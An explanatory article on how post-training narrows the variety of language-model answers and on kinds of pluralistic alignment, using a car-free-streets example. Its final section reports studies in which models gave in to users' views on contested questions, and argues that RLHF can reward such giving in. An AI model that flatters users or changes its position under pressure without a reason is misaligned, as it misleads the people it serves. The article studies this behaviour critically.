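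Some repetition comes simply from the training data. Models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced this habit to particular training documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports 3,053 such stories in the later training data of one open model.

The training objective can narrow answers even when the data is unbiased, as it did in the 51/49 example. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes this narrowing, and that the KL penalty only holds it back. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target itself tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak, or when a program gives all correct answers the same reward. Under the target formula, equal rewards don't change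 the proportions between correct answers, so a rare correct answer stays rare. But the narrowing need not be strong in practice, since the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety.

### When variety matters

For arithmetic, less variety is mostly an improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, pretrained Olmo 3 was right on 56% of attempts and Think on 93%, and much of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Different methods can still be useful, because 16 attempts are no better than one if the model makes the same mistake in all of them.

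Part of the loss of variety on checkable tasks came from correct answers becoming more alike, rather than from errors being removed. When Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone, about 38% of the loss remained on short programming problems, and 83% remained on instructions with format rules that a program could check.

For stories, training involves a trade-off between variety and quality. The 16 stories that pretrained Olmo 3 wrote for each prompt had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different ones, and further training reduced this to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The pretrained model is a weak baseline, but a parent who wants one bedtime story is probably still better off with a trained model, though an editor who wants ideas for an anthology may not be.

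Advice is somewhere in between. The user who can't sleep before an interview needs one good suggestion, but if it doesn't work, they need a different one. On contested questions, the harm falls partly on other people, because a view can disappear from public discussion even if each reader is satisfied with their own answer. Some of Think's largest losses of variety were on such questions, including a 78% loss on prompts from PRISM.

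Users can recover some variety by changing the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest asking for five answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Asking for probabilities may not explain the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea then fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

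Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem alone. But they tested switching off the model's reasoning, which is different from asking it for alternatives. Developers can also change the training, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods for this. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

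### Five replies to a contested question

Variety alone doesn't make a model fair to people who disagree. Fifty differently worded arguments for car-free streets would still leave out the residents who oppose them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the car-free question to explain three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. The table adds personalisation and clarifying questions. The percentages are hypothetical.

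| Approach | Reply to "Should the city expand car-free streets?" | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change | The reply covers the defensible views that people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Works out what follows if access for people with limited mobility comes first, when the user asks for that | The reply is faithful to the stated perspective |
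| Distributional pluralism | Recommends the three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if that is how residents divide | The model's answers match the population's |
| Personalisation | Gives the answer that this user's past choices suggest they would like | This user prefers the reply |
| Clarifying question | Asks whether the user is deciding how to vote or preparing for a debate | The final answer suits the user's purpose |

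Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable to discuss. A developer can tell a model to present that range or have several models contribute to one reply, as in the Modular Pluralism system. There is little evidence on how well this works. Wu and Bodhwani counted 4 evaluations of Overton pluralism in the studies that met their criteria, compared with 16 of steerable and 18 of distributional pluralism. None of the four compared countries or checked whether a reply covered the views within a particular group.

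For steerable pluralism, the user can state a perspective in the prompt, or the developer can train the model on preferences labelled by group. ComPO, for example, uses people's online communities as the groups. The model may, however, rely on stereotypes. A prompt such as "Answer as a disabled person would" can lead it to invent an opinion for millions of people who disagree with each other, whereas "Put access for people with limited mobility first" gives it a priority to apply.

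Distributional pluralism has a precise target:

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ is the share of the model's answers to question $x$ that are $y$, $P_H$ is the share of people who give that answer, and $g$ is the population the developer has chosen. In the 51/49 example, a $\beta$ of 1 meets this target, and smaller values miss it by more and more.

A model can match the opinions of a whole population while making large errors about groups within it. Suppose a city has equal numbers of drivers and non-drivers, and 20% of drivers and 80% of non-drivers support expansion. A model that swaps the two groups' figures will still correctly predict 50% support overall.

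This approach suits simulations better than advice. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate, asking for several answers with probabilities brought the spread of donations much closer to that of real people. But a resident who asks for advice sees only one of the sampled answers. If 20% of residents want no change, one user in five will be advised to change nothing, whether or not that suits their case.

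A less ambitious remedy is to keep one model but neglect fewer people. Imai and colleagues found that DPO often learned the preferences of under-represented education groups less well than the overall average suggested. On the PRISM dataset, MixDPO, which lets the strength of preference vary, did better than DPO when each group counted equally and about as well when each comparison counted equally.

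### Learning about one user

A personalised preference model adds information about the user, $u$, to the reward:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ_{x,u} y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1, u) - r(x, y_2, u)\big).$$

One simple version starts with a score learned from everyone and adds a correction for each user. If a resident keeps choosing answers that begin with the costs, the correction raises the scores of such answers. But most users provide few choices to learn from, which may be partly why each person's own preferences added much less than everyone's ratings did in the *PRISM-X* experiment.

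A model needs no history with the user to ask a clarifying question. Suppose its best guess about what the user wants is right with probability $p$. A reply to the right request is worth 1, a reply to the wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of answering a question reduces the value to the user by $c$. Guessing is then worth $p$ on average and asking is worth $1 - c$, so the model should ask if $c < 1 - p$. If the guess is 51% likely to be right, even a tedious question is worthwhile. If it is 95% likely to be right, asking is worthwhile only if $c$ is less than a twentieth of the value of the right reply.

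Preference training may discourage clarifying questions. An annotator who compares single replies sees that a question delays the answer, but doesn't see the better answer that would follow. AI judges can have the same problem, as the small WildBench sample suggested. Comparing whole conversations would test these questions more fairly.

But a question can't settle a conflict of values, such as how the city should weigh drivers' journeys against other people's.

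### A list can mislead too

A model can avoid a question by setting out a range of views. A councillor who has to vote tomorrow may get little from three equally persuasive cases. A more useful reply would also explain what should decide between them, such as whether buses could carry the people who now drive and how many residents can't walk far.

Presenting a range of answers can also make a false claim look respectable. Whether closing a street pushes traffic onto the next one is a factual question, and the evidence may strongly favour one answer. How to weigh one resident's quieter street against another's longer drive is a question of values. A model can present several positions on the values and still state that one side is wrong about the traffic. Distributional pluralism has no safeguard against false claims unless the developer adds one, because a model that matched public opinion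 would repeat popular errors as often as people do.

Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. If a developer includes every view that at least 5% of residents hold, popular mistakes get included, but the concerns of wheelchair users may be left out if only 2% of residents use wheelchairs. A panel of experts could correct both errors, but then the experts decide what counts as reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to name the population whose views define success. This makes the choice easier to challenge, but it doesn't show which population is the right one.

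### Making disagreement visible

Answers tailored to each person can become flattery, because people may prefer to hear that they are right. Suppose a model tells both the 51% who favour expansion and the 49% who oppose it that they are right. Its answers match the city's opinions exactly, but nobody has read an objection to their own view.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that pluralism therefore depends on how a model handles disagreement within a conversation, as well as on the spread of its answers across users. Suppose a resident writes that closing streets is an attack on drivers and expects the model to agree. Vishwarupe and colleagues want it to do three things:

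- **Scoping:** acknowledge that any view it gives is one of several reasonable ones.
- **Signalling:** point out the conflict between the resident's view and others, such as the interests of people who walk or live on the street.
- **Repair:** change its position if the resident offers a good reason, but not because the resident insists or gets annoyed.

The model should reconsider if the resident shows that the plan would cut off the only bus to the hospital, but not if the resident only repeats the claim more forcefully.

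Vishwarupe and colleagues turned these ideas into a measure called the Pluralistic Repair Score and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions, and their revisions scored poorly on whether they were based on reasons. The researchers describe this as a small-scale illustration, and newer models may behave differently.

They also argue that RLHF makes this hard to fix. When a user is displeased, the preferred reply is often the one that gives in, and a reward model trained on such choices will score replies that give in higher. This is a serious problem if the feedback comes from the displeased user, but a developer could instead ask someone else to read the whole conversation and judge whether the model had a good reason to change its answer. A feedback button in the product can also reward agreement, even if the annotators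 did not.

The person judging the conversation would still need a standard for good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which revisions are "principled". A planner might treat a traffic study as a reason and a shopkeeper's story about lost customers as pressure, while the shopkeeper might think the story is the best evidence offered.
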